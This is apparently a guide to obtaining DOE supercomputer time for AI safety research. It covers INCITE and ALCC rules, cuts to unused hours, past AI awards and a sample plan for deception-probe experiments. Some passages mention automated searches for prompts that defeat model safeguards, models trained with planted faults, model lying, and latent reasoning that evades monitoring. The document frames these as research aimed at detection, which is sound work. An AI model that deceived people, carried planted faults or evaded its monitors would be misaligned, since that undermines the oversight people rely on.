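Teams with multiyear awards must apply for renewal each year. Renewals for 2027 were due on July 20, 2026, according to INCITE's *Renewal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. A team in its first year would have had its computing time for less than seven months by then. The instructions suggest about ten pages on achievements and four on plans for the next year. Teams report how much computing time they have used, connect that use to results where possible, and predict what they will use by December.

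Some of INCITE's instructions suit exploratory work well. Teams describe "planned or unplanned" accomplishments and explain what new investigations their results have led to. They mark each milestone in the milestone table as completed, in progress or not started, and briefly explain any serious delay. They can also add milestones that weren't in the original proposal, labelled "New". INCITE therefore expects at least some plans to change from one year to the next.

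Reviewers are also fairly lenient in the first year. INCITE tells them that second-year renewals are "typically granted" unless the project has changed scope significantly or is unlikely to make good use of the machine in the time planned. They judge whether the team has made a "reasonable attempt" to meet its milestones. If the team has missed milestones, the reviewers say whether the project should continue and why.

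If a probe fails a well-run test, the project should still count as a reasonable attempt. A team that spent six months on software problems and never ran the test would have a weaker case, though the team could explain the delay.

### What counts as a change of scope?

INCITE doesn't define a significant change of scope. If reviewers think a project has changed its scope, approach or personnel, they must reassess its merit, method and team, much as they would for a new proposal. A change of direction therefore makes the review harder, but doesn't mean automatic rejection.

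INCITE says common reasons for past refusals were too little progress toward the original goals and a change of scope that meant the project no longer met INCITE's criteria. The second reason suggests that reviewers care more about whether the new work still needs the machine than about the change itself.

The example team could still argue for renewal if its first probe failed and it switched to a different method for detecting lies in the same trillion-parameter model, because it would have the same question and still need a large machine. If it went back to small models, which don't need Frontier, it would have a poor case for renewal.

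INCITE tells teams to discuss significant changes with the program manager before they submit a renewal. It doesn't explain what a team should do if it wants to change direction long before the renewal is due. Asking the manager then would be sensible, since the centers would see the change in the team's quarterly reports anyway.

To replace its principal investigator, a team must send INCITE a request explaining the reason and the effect on the project. INCITE warns that such a change may call the project's viability into question. The risk is especially high for a five-person team, because one resignation could remove both its leader and much of its expertise.

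INCITE doesn't extend a project beyond its approved term. A team with a one-year award that needs another six months can't apply for a renewal and has to compete again with a new proposal. If the award began in January, the next deadline would fall in mid-June. The example team would have the results of its first three months by then, but perhaps not of anything that followed. If it waited until December to decide it needed more time, it would have to apply the next June and would go a full year without an INCITE allocation.

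ALCC first offered awards longer than one year in its 2026–2027 round, so no team has much experience with its renewals yet. Applicants state on the ordinary application form whether their proposal is a renewal, so renewals may share the January deadline. If so, teams would apply about seven months into their first year. DOE does not explain in the ALCC call or FAQ how it treats a project that has changed direction.

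### What happens to unused INCITE time

The centers can take time from INCITE projects that have used far less than they should and give it to other teams. INCITE's general policy sets no dates or percentages for this, but senior managers must talk to the principal investigator first. The team could then explain that it is analyzing a surprising result and will need the hours later.

Oak Ridge also has its own "INCITE Allocation Under-utilization Policy", which is in the OLCF policy guide. Any team that plans a slow start on Frontier should read it before deciding when to run its largest jobs.

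Running out of hours causes fewer problems. INCITE has no reserve hours, but a team that has used up its allocation can keep submitting jobs at lower priority and can ask whether another program has spare hours. A team that is unsure how many hours a campaign will need can therefore request a realistic amount and still have some chance of finishing if the estimate is too low.

### How ALCC cuts unused time

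ALCC has much more exact rules. For the 2026–2027 year, it checks every project on November 1 and March 1, four and eight months after the awards begin. The thresholds come from the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*:

| Date | Share of allocation used | Share of unused hours that the project loses |
|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2026 | under 10% | 25% |
| November 1, 2026 | 10% to 25% | 15% |
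| March 1, 2027 | under 25% | 50% |
| March 1, 2027 | 25% to 50% | 25% |

Suppose a project has 400,000 node-hours and has used 20,000 by November 1. That is 5% of its allocation, so it loses a quarter of the 380,000 hours it hasn't used, or 95,000, and has 285,000 left. By March 1 it has used another 40,000, for a total of 60,000, and has 245,000 left. That total is 15% of its original allocation, or about 20% of the reduced one. Both are under 25%, so it loses half of what remains, or 122,500.

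The team then has 122,500 node-hours for the last four months. It has lost 217,500 unused node-hours, more than half of its original award. To avoid both cuts, it would have needed to use 100,000 node-hours by November and 200,000 by March.

The same rules would cause problems for the example project. If it won about 207,000 node-hours, it would use 17,500 in the first three months and keep the rest for the large campaign. If it hadn't started the campaign by November 1, it would have used only 8% of its allocation and would lose about 47,000 node-hours, leaving enough for only three-quarters of the campaign. Running the whole campaign in October would avoid the cut, but if the personnel checks had delayed the project's start until July 18, its three months of tests would end only two weeks before November 1.

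A team can ask for an exemption. DOE emails the principal investigator two weeks before each cut, and the investigator must reply in writing at least a week before the cut. DOE decides each case separately and doesn't publish its criteria. A team would probably have a better case if its milestone table had shown from the start that most of the hours depended on an early result. A plan to keep hours for experiments the team hadn't yet thought of would be harder to defend.

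DOE has made these rules stricter for teams that start slowly. An earlier round had only one cut, on January 15, 2025, according to the DOE Office of Science's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC)*. Teams in that round had six and a half months before the cut, compared with four months before the first cut in 2026–2027. DOE reassigns the hours it cuts to other ALCC projects, so a team whose probe worked early might get some of them.

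Any hours left after both cuts expire at the end of the ALCC year. NERSC, at Berkeley, automatically moves unused ALCC time from December into January, but no time carries over past June 30.

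## Which AI projects close to safety research have won time?

No project described in INCITE's 2026 awards has AI safety as its stated aim, and no title in Oak Ridge's 2024 discretionary lists mentions it. A few winners have studied questions related to safety, usually while working on something else. The clearest case is a University of Maryland group that won INCITE time to train new kinds of AI models and also studied how large models memorize their training data.

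### What the 2026 INCITE winners do with AI

INCITE's file of 2026 awards summarizes 75 projects in at least a paragraph each. The table sorts them by how their titles and summaries refer to AI, including machine learning. It omits three other names listed in the file's index (Gangrade, Collins and Kotamarthi).

| Role of AI in the project | Projects |
|---|---|
| AI models are the main subject | 1 |
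| The team builds or uses AI to study something else | 23 |
| AI appears only as a later use for the data, or as a source of inputs | 6 |
| None mentioned | 45 |

Some of these projects were hard to classify. A project that trains a neural network to replace a slow physics calculation is in the second row, even if the network is a small part of the work. A project whose team hopes its turbulence data will someday help other people train AI models is in the third row.

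The only project in the first row is AuroraGPT, led by Rick Stevens of Argonne and the University of Chicago. It builds language models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters, trained on general text, computer code and scientific data. Its place in that row is debatable because the models are meant for scientists, and moving it to the second row would leave no 2026 project about AI for its own sake.

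INCITE does give substantial time to AI, however. AuroraGPT and eight projects in the second row build or train foundation models for subjects that include medicine, plants, genomes and turbulence. Together they received about 22% of the time INCITE awarded on Aurora and 7% of its time on Frontier. Reviewers who had seen those proposals would find a safety team's technical plan familiar but its research question unusual.

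One of the eight is a useful precedent for the example team, because INCITE accepted a plan to bring someone else's very large language model to Frontier. Daniel Jacobson, at Oak Ridge, received 750,000 node-hours there to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, on networks of genes and proteins. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of that model needs 800 GB, so it would just about fit on two nodes. The example team's model is two and a half times as large.

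### Words that mean something else

Several descriptions use AI safety terms in a different sense. In Jacobson's project, "Mechanistic Large Language Model for Biological Network Reasoning", the mechanisms are biological, whereas to a safety researcher "mechanistic" suggests the study of how a model works inside.

The word "trustworthy" is even more misleading. Pei Zhang, also at Oak Ridge, received 650,000 node-hours on Frontier for a "trustworthy" foundation model of turbulence. According to the summary, deep learning models often fail to generalize, so "trustworthy" presumably means that the model's predictions stay accurate on new flows. In the 2025 round, Vyacheslav Bryantsev of Oak Ridge won 780,000 node-hours on Frontier for "trustworthy" AI modeling of molten salts, according to Argonne National Laboratory.

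The AuroraGPT team also promises "aligned" models. Its summary uses the word alongside instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) and reinforcement learning for chat interfaces. This is alignment work in the narrow sense of making a model do what its user asks. Nothing in the summary suggests that the team will check whether the model deceives anyone.

A safety team that calls its work "trustworthy" AI should explain the term, because a reviewer from physics will probably take it to mean that a model's predictions come with error bars.

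### The Maryland project

Abhinav Bhatele, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, won 600,000 node-hours on Frontier, 50,000 on Aurora and 100,000 on Polaris in the 2024 round. INCITE described his aim as training "emerging innovative neural network architectures at scale" and making them openly available. The project studies AI itself rather than applying it to another science, and it received more time than the whole example project would need.

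His group's best-known result from Frontier is mostly about speed. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) presented AxoNN, open-source software that splits the training of a large language model across thousands of GPUs. AxoNN reached 1.38 billion billion operations a second on Frontier.

The same paper includes the memorization study. Language models sometimes repeat training text word for word, which is a privacy problem if the text contains personal details. The researchers trained open-weight models of different sizes on selected documents and tested whether the models could reproduce them. They found that large enough models can memorize text after seeing it only once, which they call "catastrophic memorization". They also tested a remedy that skips some of the words in each passage during training so that the model never learns the complete sequence. For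 this work, they trained a 405-billion-parameter model further on Frontier.

This is the strongest precedent for safety research on a DOE machine. The experiment needed very large models because the effect grows with model size, and the example team would have to make the same argument about deception. But the experiment was a by-product of other work. INCITE's description of the award doesn't mention privacy or memorization, and the paper presents the problem as a side effect of scale. The group could study it because they already had fast software and a large allocation.

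The outcome of such work can be uncertain. For a later paper, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish, Jain and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model on Frontier, probably with time from the same award. The model can repeat some of its layers to work longer on a hard problem, without writing out its reasoning. The first two large-scale training runs failed. In one, the model's internal states became nearly identical for every word, and in the other it learned to ignore the repeated steps. The team changed the design and succeeded on the third try.

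The paper's aim was a more capable model, but it interests safety researchers because a model that reasons without words is harder to monitor. It also shows that a team can change its design after a failure and still produce what it promised. Bhatele's group had proposed to train new architectures, and it was still doing so after two failed runs. The example team would be making a bigger change if its probe failed and it abandoned the large model.

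The successful run used 512 nodes, about 5% of Frontier, in 21 sessions of up to 12 hours. It used at most 129,000 node-hours, roughly a fifth of the Frontier award. A project can evidently get an important result from runs well below INCITE's 20% mark, although the group's speed tests used a much larger part of the machine.

### Crivelli's medical models

Silvia Crivelli of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has won INCITE time at least twice for language models that read medical records. In the 2024 round, she received 200,000 node-hours on Frontier for models to support public health surveillance. For 2026, she received 700,000 node-hours on Frontier and 100,000 on Aurora.

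Her team works with more than 20 years of health records from millions of US veterans. According to INCITE, the team has used INCITE time to train two models from scratch on those records, with 1.62 billion and 13.6 billion parameters. Both can process only 4,096 tokens at once, while the average patient's history is more than 126,000 tokens long. The team now plans a 100-billion-parameter model that can process much longer histories, and will use it to identify patients at high risk of suicide and predict how frailty develops.

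The new project will also develop "explainability techniques" so that doctors can understand the model's behavior. None of the other 74 descriptions comes as close to interpretability, though the project's purpose is medical and explanation is one of several tasks. A safety team could similarly propose a model that some field of science needs and make the study of its inner workings a named part of the plan. But the team would then have to build a medical or scientific model that it may not want.

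Crivelli's project also raises the issue of personal data, which INCITE's staff say is not allowed on the machines. Abraham and colleagues describe a separate protected environment at Oak Ridge for data covered by US health privacy law or arms export rules. Researchers who need real conversation logs could ask whether Oak Ridge would accept them there, but it may refuse because such logs are not usually health records.

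### Open models from Montreal

Irina Rish won time on Summit, Oak Ridge's previous supercomputer, in INCITE's 2023 round. Her laboratory at the University of Montreal shared the award with LAION and EleutherAI, two groups that promote open AI research. Their project was called "Scalable Foundation Models for Transferable Generalist AI".

One result was RedPajama-INCITE, a family of open language models with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which Weber, Fu, Anthony and colleagues (2024) describe in *RedPajama*. The models came with a public copy of their training data, so safety researchers can check whether a model learned a behavior from that data. However, the project's purpose was to give outsiders an alternative to closed commercial models.

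Rish kept using Summit after that award. Oak Ridge's 2024 list includes a project of hers on models that handle both text and images, which was allocated 250,000 node-hours and used nearly 1.1 million. The list seems to include SummitPLUS projects, so this was probably one of them. Her project titles describe general AI research, not biology or physics.

### Small awards that come closer

The project titles closest to safety research are on the discretionary lists. Of the 200 or so discretionary projects active on Frontier in 2024, roughly ten appear to be about AI models or training methods in general, and about 30 appear to apply AI to another science. These counts are estimates based only on titles, some of which are vague ("Quantum + AI" could belong to either group).

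Abraham and colleagues list these five projects with their most recent allocations and the hours they used that year:

| Leader and institution | Project | Machine | Node-hours allocated | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Inman, Georgia Tech | Large Scale Formal Verification of Neural Networks | Frontier | 12,500 | 42,438 |
| Josh Arnold, Oak Ridge | Scalable AI Model Vulnerability Evaluation | Frontier | 20,000 | 69 |
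| Noah Smith, Allen Institute for AI | OLMo v.2.0 | Frontier | 20,000 | 0 |
| Yuankai Huo, Vanderbilt | making medical images "unlearnable" to prevent data leaks | Summit | 100,000 | 1,925 |
| John Winder, Johns Hopkins | Exploring Iterative Reasoning in LLMs | Summit | 175,000 | 2 |

Inman's project is probably the closest to safety in its stated purpose. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as required. For a neural network, that might mean proving that no small change to an image of a stop sign can make the network misclassify it. Such proofs require enormous amounts of computation as networks grow, so the project had a natural reason to use a supercomputer. The project was also the only discretionary one listed in Frontier's "Enhanced Enclave", so it may have involved sensitive data or a sensitive application.

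Arnold's title describes searching for weaknesses in AI models automatically and in bulk, as many safety teams do. His project had used only 69 node-hours by the end of 2024. It may have started late in the year, so we can't tell much from this figure about whether the approach worked.

Smith's award is also encouraging, because Oak Ridge was evidently willing to let a nonprofit, the Allen Institute for AI, lead an AI project. DOE's ALCC rules leave unclear whether that is allowed. OLMo is the institute's family of language models, released with their training data and code. However, the team hadn't used any of its time on Frontier.

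Four of the five projects used less than 2% of their allocated time. They are much stronger evidence that a team can get time for such work than that it can then do the work. The fifth project, Inman's, used more than three times its latest allocation.

### ALCC's awards

ALCC made 56 awards for 2025–2026, 25 of them on Argonne's machines, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. The Department of Energy mentioned "developing foundational models for AI" as one of the uses for that round, so the program supports work on large AI models.

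A list of ALCC awards from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility includes six in computer science. The largest is 600,000 node-hours on Aurora, nearly three times the example project's maximum need. But "computer science" also covers quantum algorithms and data storage, among other subjects, so the award can't be counted as a precedent for AI research.

Teams inside the national laboratories also combine time from different programs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that six of its projects won time from INCITE or the NAIRR Pilot to train foundation models for science. Laboratory staff lead many of the AI projects described here, including AuroraGPT and both of Crivelli's. They know the machines and the people who run them, so an outside safety team might benefit from recruiting a laboratory staff member as a co-investigator.

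### How the National Deep Inference Fabric gets its computing time

In 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $9 million to a group led by David Bau at Northeastern University to create the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service built for the kind of experiment the example team has in mind. It lets researchers examine the internals of large open-weight models without having to run the models themselves.

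*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus, Todd and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. NDIF keeps a model loaded on its own GPUs. Researchers use NNsight, a free software library, on an ordinary computer to specify which activations to record or change. The library sends those instructions to NDIF, which runs the model and returns the results. Many researchers can share one copy of a model, so they don't each need several nodes' worth of memory to run a one-minute test.

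NDIF runs on GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, whose Delta machines NSF also funds. NDIF's operators arrange the computing time, so users don't each have to win an allocation.

The arrangement suits exploratory work because a researcher can switch ideas within a day without revising a milestone table. If NDIF hosted a suitable model, the example team could do much of its first three months of work there. It could then apply to DOE with a working probe, which would remove the biggest uncertainty from its plan.

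NDIF would not replace Frontier for the large campaign, because its users share hardware and depend on the models it hosts. A team that wanted to run hundreds of copies of a trillion-parameter model for three days would still need a very large machine.

### Were safety proposals rejected, or did nobody apply?

The award lists include only winning projects, so a list with no safety projects doesn't show whether any safety teams applied.

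INCITE accepted 46% of new proposals in the 2026 round. A single safety team with average chances would therefore have had roughly a 54% chance of rejection, so its absence from the list would be unsurprising. The chance of every team being rejected falls to about 16% with three such teams and below 5% with five. It is therefore unlikely that many safety teams applied with proposals as competitive as everyone else's.

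Two explanations remain. Few safety researchers may have applied, since much of their work uses small models or rented GPUs and they may never have thought of DOE. Or more may have applied and done worse than average, because their plans were vague or reviewers didn't see why the work needed a leadership-class supercomputer. The first seems more likely, but only INCITE's staff could say for certain.

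Short descriptions can also leave out relevant work. INCITE's one-line summary of Bhatele's award doesn't indicate that his group would publish a study of memorization, and other winners may have done similar work.

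## Could a team with an unsettled plan pass these reviews?

INCITE and ALCC would probably both reject the example project as first described, but it could well win a small discretionary award. The team could improve its chances by rewriting the plan, without pretending to know what it will find. But a new plan wouldn't get the team a DOE sponsor, and it would do little to show that the work needs Frontier.

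### Rating the example project

The ratings in this table are the author's judgments, based on each program's published criteria. The author assumed that the team can pay salaries for a year and has software that works on Nvidia GPUs, but has never used Frontier.

| Program | Criterion | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Impact | fairly strong | Deception matters, but the team must show that large models differ from small ones |
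| INCITE | Developed method | middling | Probes are a known technique, but the team has no method for the later months |
| INCITE | Clear milestones | weak | Nine of the twelve months depend on an unknown result |
| INCITE | Tested production code | weak | The team has no measurements from AMD GPUs |
| INCITE | Need for the machine | weak | One copy of the model fits on a few nodes |
| ALCC | Mission relevance | middling | The team can use scenarios from scientific work |
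| ALCC | Sponsor | weak | No DOE official has asked for this research |
| ALCC | Funding | strong | The grant covers the whole period |
| ALCC | Computing plan | middling | The team can estimate its first stage well and the rest poorly |
| Discretionary | Project role | strong | The first three months are an exploratory pilot |
| Discretionary | Evidence | middling | The team can show working software, but not on Frontier |

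The weak rating for code is the easiest to fix. Berrill and colleagues tell teams that can't show runs at full production scale to provide "a very tight story about how you will succeed". The example team can make that case for its large campaign because the copies of the model run independently. It mainly needs a short pilot on Frontier to show that the first few copies run well.

Risk alone shouldn't rule out the project at ALCC. In its *2020 ALCC Review Questions*, the DOE Office of Science asks reviewers to weigh a project's risks against its potential to advance science of interest to DOE or to broaden the community of supercomputer users. A safety team can offer the second benefit just by being new to that community. But a reviewer who sees little of interest to DOE has much less to weigh against the risk.

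Discretionary time looks much more promising. ALCF's *allocation programs and awards* page lists "exploratory work" and preparing larger proposals as separate uses of this time, and the DOE Office of Science also calls these allocations exploratory. According to INCITE (2025), reviewers mainly consider a request's strategic impact and feasibility.

At Oak Ridge, the team should apply for the role that covers exploratory pilots. It could support its application with a successful run of the model on another GPU machine, an estimate of the hours needed and a short account of what the pilot will help the team decide. An award isn't automatic. OLCF tells its referees that it limits the number of projects it accepts so that staff can work closely with each one.

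### Why it might win

INCITE puts scientific impact ahead of technical readiness, so a team with an important question and a slightly rough plan can outrank one with a perfect plan for a less important question.

This kind of work is also less unusual than it may look to a physicist. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reports on a National Science Foundation workshop whose participants named ten kinds of AI research that immediately need large-scale resources. The example team wants to do two of them, analyzing pre-trained models and probing models by running inputs through them.

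Its large campaign also has a suitable form for INCITE, which lists "parameter sweeps" and "design of experiments" among the collections of small runs that can count as capability computing. A campaign that varies the topic, wording and reward in each scenario is a parameter sweep.

The team can admit in an ALCC proposal that its probe may fail, because DOE wants high-risk work. ALCC also doesn't require the team to prove that hundreds of copies will run at once.

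Other scientists change their plans too, and INCITE has procedures for this. Berrill and colleagues say that INCITE will track later changes in scope through the milestone table, and teams that apply for renewal can report delays and add new milestones.

At one DOE center, ALCF, the *APEX Proposal Requirements and Submissions Instructions* tell applicants to "explain the experimental or exploratory nature of your AI approach". With a proposal of only five pages, teams could request up to 250,000 node-hours a year on Aurora, probably more than the whole example project would need. Projects last two years, with a review after the first, and some teams work with a postdoctoral researcher paid by Argonne, according to ALCF's *AI Program for EXploration (APEX)*.

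The example team couldn't get time through APEX, because the program is for applying AI to science. But APEX shows that a DOE center can welcome exploration and still require "clear, measurable objectives" in the same proposal.

### Why it would probably lose

High impact can't fully make up for a vague plan at INCITE, because the scientists who judge impact also judge the milestones. The panel gives a proposal credit for an important question but marks it down if the second half of its milestone table is empty.

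The team would find it harder to show that it needs the machine. Berrill and colleagues warn that reviewers "scrutinize whether another allocation program may be a better fit", and reviewers could easily find one. The APEX instructions list Tara, an Argonne machine with more than 600 nodes, each with four Nvidia H200 GPUs. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so five nodes would hold the trillion-parameter model comfortably and Tara could run about 120 copies at once. If each copy ran as fast as on Frontier, the whole campaign would take a little over eight days.

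The team couldn't expect to have Tara to itself, and it isn't clear who outside APEX can use it. But even with a tenth of the machine, the team could finish the campaign in about 12 weeks, which reviewers would probably consider reasonable for a one-year project. The team could fairly answer that it has no access to Tara or anything like it. However, INCITE's definition of a smaller system includes machines available through other programs, and a reviewer may expect the team to have tried those first.

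Competitors will also have much more mature software than a five-person team with a new program for recording activations. For example, USQCD, a collaboration of American physicists who simulate quarks and gluons, helped individual researchers get time on leadership machines, and its shared software gave the centers confidence that the researchers would use the time efficiently, according to *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026).

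INCITE promises to consider the short history of AI on these machines. Safety researchers could also share their software, as USQCD did. If one group got the NNsight library to run well on Frontier and published its measurements, every later team could build on that work. That would be a sensible project for a discretionary award in software development.

The comparison with other sciences that change their plans is limited, because the example team's computing needs could change much more. When a team that simulates turbulence changes its plan, it usually keeps the same program and still needs a large part of the machine. If the example team's probe fails, its next experiment might need four nodes instead of 1,960, and the centers would then have to find another use for nearly all the time they had set aside.

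For ALCC, no DOE office has clearly claimed this subject, but the team could find out whether one might by sending a one-page summary to a program manager in ASCR months before the deadline. If nobody shows any interest, the team can skip writing the 15-page proposal.

### What researchers have said about the rules

The AI researchers Gil and Jha argue that allocation rules may put researchers in their field at a disadvantage. They write that the AI research with the greatest need for computing tends to be "highly exploratory", with methods that "may be immature by design". To get time on a shared machine, however, researchers have to describe what they will do and what results they expect.

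They also describe a mismatch in pace. AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, with one deadline after another, and may have to rethink their whole approach when some experiments fail. Many prefer to own a few GPUs that are always available. Much academic AI research consists of small projects that don't justify a long application, which may be another reason so few safety projects appear on DOE's award lists.

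The workshop was about a planned national resource for AI research, not INCITE or ALCC. The *Blueprint* criticizes the leadership computing facilities directly. It argues that they award time based on "promised outcomes", which works for traditional computational science but is "incompatible with enabling AI/ML research". In AI, the useful product is often the experiment itself and how well it performed. Under the current rules, most such work would count as "wasted compute".

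This criticism deserves some weight because it comes from particle physics, a field that has used these machines for years. But the *Blueprint* also argues for giving that field more AI resources, so it isn't neutral. It recommends that DOE update its allocation policies and use the American Science Cloud, its effort to provide shared computing and data for AI, for exploratory work. If that happens, the cloud may suit safety teams better than any of the three programs.

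An unsettled plan is not always incompatible with these reviews, however. INCITE has given large awards to teams that train new AI models, such as the University of Maryland group, and such a team can change its methods along the way and still deliver the model it promised. A safety team usually promises an answer, which may be that the probe doesn't work. So the rules seem to favor AI projects that end in a working model over those that end in a finding.

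Node-hours may be a poor measure of progress in any science. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a study of British computing facilities, quotes a director who considers the amount of science from an allocation "poorly correlated with the allocation units being used". Most users lack the experience needed to predict how much science a given number of hours will produce, and a safety team on its first supercomputer surely lacks it too.

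But the centers have to ration their time. *FAIR-Compute* compares two British facilities that do this differently. JASMIN, where storage is the scarce resource, shares computing time fairly informally among groups of users. DiRAC, where computing time is scarce, awards hours through peer review, and unused hours expire every quarter. Frontier is more like DiRAC, so DOE is unlikely to relax its rules much while demand for the machine stays so high.

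None of these documents discusses safety research, and none comes from DOE's own advisers. They support the view that exploratory AI projects start at a disadvantage, but they don't measure how large it is.

### Rewriting the plan without guessing the results

The example team's original plan is to find out whether a probe works and then decide what to do. The team could instead ask, for example, which kinds of lies a probe can detect in a trillion-parameter model and where it fails. That question has a useful answer even if the first probe does badly.

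The team would decide in advance on the model, the method for recording activations and testing probes, and the date and rule for each decision. It would leave the hypotheses open, so it wouldn't have to predict which probe will perform best, which subjects will prove difficult, or whether lies the model is prompted to tell look the same inside the model as spontaneous ones.

It should also test several kinds of probe instead of one, so that it is less likely to reach its decision date with nothing that works. Nearly all the computing goes into running the model. A probe is a very small program that reads the resulting numbers, called activations, so testing four probes on the same activations takes hardly more computing than testing one.

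The decision rule could be that a probe passes if, on subjects absent from its training data, it detects at least 80% of spontaneous lies and wrongly flags no more than 5% of honest answers. These thresholds are only examples. The team would need to defend its own and set them before seeing the results, so that reviewers know what would trigger the large campaign.

The sample milestones below use INCITE's headings and a start date of February 1, 2027, which Berrill and colleagues give for the coming awards. INCITE awards usually start a month earlier, in January.

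| | 1. Build and test the probes | 2. Find where they work and fail | 3. Check them on planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Frontier | Frontier | Frontier |
| Node-hours | 17,500 | 190,000 if a probe passes, 60,000 if none does | 4,800 |
| Nodes in production runs | 64 | 1,960 | 800 |
| Temporary storage | 84 TB for 6 months | 84 TB for 5 months | 3 TB for 3 months |
| Archival storage | 10 TB | 10 TB | 3 TB |
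| Software | program that runs the model and records activations | the same program, with a workflow manager | program for training small models |
| Tasks | train four kinds of probe on instructed lies, then test them on spontaneous lies about other subjects | if a probe passes, test it on up to a million scenarios; if none does, alter activations and train new probes on spontaneous lies | train 200 small models to lie under known conditions, then run the same tests on them |
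| Dependencies | AMD version of the software | decision on May 1 | methods from milestone 1 |
| Dates | February 1 to April 30 | May 15 to September 30 | June 1 to August 31 |

The storage figures assume that the team saves activations from six of the model's 60 layers for a billion tokens. In the second milestone, the team would discard all other activations as soon as it had run the probes on them.

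This plan needs 212,300 node-hours if a probe passes and 82,300 if none does. The team could offer to release the other 130,000 by June 1 if no probe passes, while the center still has time to give them to someone else. INCITE has no formal procedure for such an offer, but the centers already reassign time that projects don't use. Reviewers may prefer a range to a single confident number. However, 82,300 node-hours is below what INCITE normally considers.

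The third milestone was originally the fallback if the probe failed. In this version the team does it whether or not the probe fails, because planted faults show whether a probe has really detected lying, and the training takes only about 2% of the larger total. The team could do this part elsewhere if reviewers objected to small models on Frontier.

A fixed plan can also stop researchers from following up surprises, which is the point of exploratory work. The team can allow for this by describing exploratory runs in Berrill and colleagues' format. For example, it could add 250 runs of ten hours on eight nodes each (20,000 node-hours) to the second milestone. Reviewers would then see how much time the team wants for unplanned work and when it will use it. A reserve of about 9% of the total seems defensible, but one of 50% would bring back the original problem.

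For ALCC, the team would move its start date to July and run the large campaign in October, before DOE first cuts unused time.

In the author's judgment, the new plan raises the proposal's INCITE ratings from weak to fairly strong for milestones and from middling to strong for method. It also improves the ALCC rating for the computing plan. The ratings for tested code, sponsorship and need for the machine don't change. At a guess, the original proposal would have less than a 10% chance at INCITE, and the new one, with measurements from a pilot, perhaps 20%. That is still less than half the average success rate for new proposals, mainly because the model fits on so few nodes. At ALCC, a willing sponsor would probably help more than any change to the plan.

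If the team can wait, it should complete the first milestone on discretionary time before it applies for anything else. With a working probe, it needs to propose only one version of the large campaign and can report measured speeds instead of guesses.

### Which kinds of safety work fit best?

Large sweeps of tests suit these reviews well because researchers can list the runs in advance without knowing the results. A team might test how a model's honesty changes with the subject, the language, the length of the conversation and the reward for lying. Once it has decided how many values of each to test, it can multiply those numbers to get the number of runs and then estimate the node-hours. It still has to explain why a smaller machine wouldn't be enough.

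Tests in which each round depends on the last can also work if software chooses the next round. For example, a program might search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, keep the most successful ones and vary them in the next round. The team can't predict what the program will find, but it can fix the number and size of the rounds in advance.

Training many variants of a model is probably the best fit. A team might want to know which planted faults survive later safety training. Testing five kinds of fault, four model sizes and 25 random starting points would take 500 training runs. If all the runs happened at once on four nodes each, they would fill just over a fifth of Frontier. At six hours per run, they would use only 12,000 node-hours in total, which is the size of a discretionary award. To reach INCITE's expected 500,000 node-hours, each run would have to use about 1,000, which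 would require much larger models or much longer training. Larger models would also strengthen the team's case for a leadership machine, because the nodes that train a single model exchange data constantly and need a fast network.

The worst fit is interactive study of one model, in which a researcher changes an activation, looks at the answer, thinks for ten minutes and tries something else. Supercomputers mostly run jobs in batches. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) explains that users must state in advance how many processors they want and for how long, and then wait in a queue. *FAIR-Compute* finds batch processing poorly suited to developing software, which also involves many short attempts.

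A researcher could reserve eight nodes for eight hours each working day and use them interactively. Over 250 days, that would take 16,000 node-hours, which fits within a typical discretionary award. But the GPUs would sit idle while the researcher was thinking, and the center would have good reason to object.

Researchers can avoid this waste by using a shared service such as the National Deep Inference Fabric. Argonne also runs services that use open-weight models to answer prompts on two of its smaller machines, Sophia and Metis, and it offered to host custom models for APEX teams. Such services normally return only text, so a team would have to ask whether Argonne could also let it record activations.

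INCITE has shown some interest in less conventional ways of working. It lists "complex and interactive workflows" among its suggested AI topics, and on its 2027 application form it asks whether a project needs special services such as on-demand or near-real-time computing. Berrill and colleagues say that users of the machines may not commonly need these services, so a team that wants them should talk to the center before it applies.
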